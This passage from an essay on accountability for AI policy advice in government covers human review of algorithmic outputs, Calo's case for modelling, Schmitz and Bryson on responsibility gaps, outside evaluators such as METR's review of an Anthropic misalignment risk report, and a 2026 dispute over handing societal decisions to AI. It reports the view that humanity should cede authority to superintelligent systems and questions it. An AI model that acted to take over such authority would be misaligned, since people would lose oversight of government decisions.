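The method could make selective adherence worse, because people who commit themselves to a view may defend it more stubbornly. An official could also write the note afterwards, so the system should record when it was written. The method is unproven as a way of correcting advice, but the notes would give a later inquiry evidence that would be hard to get any other way.

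### Reviewers and later inquiries

Independent reviewers found faults at JPMorgan, in the Vietnam statistics and in the 2020 exam grades, but they lacked the power to stop anything. At the rail department, some reviews were also too narrow to find the error.

Inquiries came too late to correct the model, but they did more than any other safeguard to establish who had done what. Even so, the penalties mostly fell on companies, or on officials rather than ministers.

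An inquiry into a decision based on AI advice would need records from the supplier as well as the government. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, suggests using procurement for a similar purpose. A government would make suppliers show that their systems stay within its limits before awarding them a contract. The contract could also require the supplier to keep records and old versions of the system for a set number of years. The best time to ask for this is before the department depends on the product.

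### Why human review of each output often fails

The most common safeguard required by laws on automated decisions is a person who checks each output. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) sorts 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world into three groups.

| Approach | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | A token human involvement is enough to avoid the rule |
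| Stress that a person has discretion | 14 | People are bad at judging when to overrule an algorithm |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines the word, and its usual ingredients are hard to achieve or do little good |

Some of the evidence for the second objection comes from real use. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule algorithms, but frequently to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. Several studies also found that judges were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

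One difficulty with human review is that it can add more errors than it removes when a system is usually right. Organisations mostly use such systems, so errors are rare and hard to spot, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explained to its workshop participants. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases. A reviewer catches half of them but also wrongly overrules 2% of the 9,900 correct answers. The review leaves 50 of the original mistakes and adds 198 new ones, raising the total from 100 to 248.

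Departments can send reviewers only the doubtful cases, but they must identify those cases correctly. Yorke tried a rule that referred any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. In the standard setup, it referred 36% of the answers, and the remaining answers were noticeably more accurate than average. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the same rule referred only 0.9%, and the remaining answers were hardly more accurate than average. A policy of having humans review uncertain cases can therefore provide a substantial check or almost none. The result does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident, because the program may have read the score before the model reached its final answer.

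Green's larger complaint is that the requirement gives false security. A government can defend a poor system by pointing to the reviewer, then blame the reviewer when the system fails. Santoro adds that the reviewer comes in only after other people have decided what the system should aim for and which data it uses. A caseworker who checks each benefit refusal can't correct a system designed above all to save money.

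But the case against human review is weaker than the number of studies suggests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research either uses artificial tasks or is purely conceptual. Green himself cites a study of child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overruled many of an algorithm's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a group who did better than an algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they used information it did not have.

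Human review is therefore most promising when the reviewer has relevant knowledge the system lacks and enough time to use it. A specialist checking one housing briefing is better placed than a clerk approving 200 permits a day. So the research is a serious warning for governments that want AI agents to process applications, but a weaker one for a minister who asks AI for advice on a single policy.

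Green would keep human review but make agencies prove that it works. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that its reviewers improve the results, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, much as the Basel rules put it on a bank whose model had too many exceptions. This approach suits a system with one purpose, such as scoring defendants, but is less suitable for a general chatbot, which an official may use for tasks as different as writing a speech and drafting a tax proposal.

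### Two arguments against giving up on AI advice

Calo (2022) argues in *Modeling Through* that keeping computers out of policy altogether has drawbacks too. He starts from a 1959 essay by the political economist Charles Lindblom, who thought officials could never foresee all the effects of a policy and so had to "muddle through", changing one thing at a time and repairing the damage as it appeared. Calo replies that this "makes guinea pigs out of our citizenry", and that better models could reveal some of the damage in advance.

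In one of Calo's examples, researchers simulated false stories spreading on Twitter and tested common remedies, such as removing posts or banning accounts. Few did much alone, but a combination reduced the spread by as much as half. A company that tested one remedy at a time on real users might have concluded that nothing worked. Calo also points to weather forecasting, where better models save lives.

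Some of the historical cases support him. British ministers would have benefited from a model of what a lockdown would cost, and the Congressional Budget Office's estimates have made it harder for politicians to hide how much their plans would cost.

Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, which is a large part of why they improve. A government that reforms pensions gets one result, decades later, mixed up with the effects of everything else that has happened. Calo recognises that policy is harder than weather forecasting and lists six dangers: loss of privacy, models that suddenly stop working, human bias in the data, automation bias, hidden value judgements and the dehumanising of government.

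His example of a hidden value judgement involves Jay Forrester, whose world model preceded World3 and who had also written a book on cities that assumed help for the poor would backfire. The designer of SimCity built the book's ideas into the game, so players did well by following a theory they had never heard of. Readers of the book could at least see Forrester's position, but people who ask a chatbot about policy, like SimCity's players, may not see the assumptions behind what it tells them.

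In *Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation*, Wagner finds that American regulators too often treat models as "answer machines", and that the parties to a dispute exploit this. Calo's hopes therefore depend on officials using models to explore questions, a habit that chatbots do little to encourage because they give finished answers.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that AI doesn't inevitably leave gaps in which nobody is responsible. When such gaps appear, they say, it is because somebody designed the system or the institution badly. They call a gap an "ethics sink" when people hide it by treating the AI itself as responsible. They argue that an AI system can't be responsible in the sense a bureaucracy needs, because punishment has no lasting effect on it. Its operators can delete its memory or change how it responds to incentives.

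One proposal sets out three rules. Organisations should keep clear and fair lines of human accountability, make sure people can verify that the AI works correctly, and introduce it only where it harms neither the faithful execution of laws nor the long-term stability of government. Officials don't need to know how the system works internally, just as they don't need to know how a colleague's brain works. For example, if an AI marks where two documents disagree, a person can check its work by reading both.

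The historical cases mostly support the claim that institutional choices, rather than the models themselves, weakened responsibility. The owner's post at the rail department was left vacant, and the rating of mortgage securities was split between two groups that did not check each other's assumptions, though nothing about the models required either arrangement.

Schmitz and Bryson's second rule is harder to follow than they suggest. They hold that people can always check an AI's work in a bureaucracy as long as its inputs and outputs remain readable. But an official can read a prediction that a tariff will create jobs, check its sources, arithmetic and reasoning, and still be unable to tell whether it is true. If the rule covers conclusions, it excludes much of the advice ministers most want.

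They also warn that widespread use of the same AI could make officials' moral views less varied. Some officials question orders or expose wrongdoing partly because their moral views differ from their colleagues', and rules about records or signatures would not replace those officials.

### What outside evaluators examine

Outsiders now examine some of the companies that build AI advisers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other groups. All four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

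METR had already criticised Anthropic, its host. On 20 October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* tentatively agreed with the company that misalignment, where AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Few reviewers in the nine cases had both this much access and the freedom to publish.

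Illinois has passed the first American state law requiring large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Six companies have also made a voluntary promise to the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

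In the European Union, the main duties for high-risk uses of AI were due to take effect in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that many will now apply from 2 December 2027. Suppliers will have to state how accurate their systems are, but Yorke notes that they may assess their own compliance for many of these uses.

The evaluators and auditors examine the safety of AI systems, not the quality of their advice on a given policy. METR considers whether a model might cause a catastrophe, and has no reason to check the model's advice to a minister on rent control. The European rules on accuracy are more relevant, but they cover how well a system performs a listed task rather than whether a particular recommendation was sound. A government that defended a policy by citing a supplier's clean audit would be relying on the authority of a test that had not assessed the advice behind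 the policy.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 leaders of the AI companies argued in public about whether people should eventually let AI decide. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems (those far more capable than people), and thought that in many cases it should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying it makes little sense for people to keep driving once statistics show that the cars are safer.

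Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that belief in an eventual handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

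Mills also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI where lives are at stake. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. He replied to Mills the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

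Amodei opposes AI that governs society but often favours AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

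All these executives sell AI and benefit commercially from sounding reassuring, so their statements are weak evidence of what they will build. The comparison with cars is weaker for government because accident statistics can show that a car drives well, but nobody has a comparable record of thousands of similar pension reforms.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but policy advice fits neither half of it. An AI adviser neither governs nor finishes the task, because a minister still has to sign. A cabinet that followed its AI adviser every time would keep all its legal powers, and each of these executives could still describe the arrangement as under human control.
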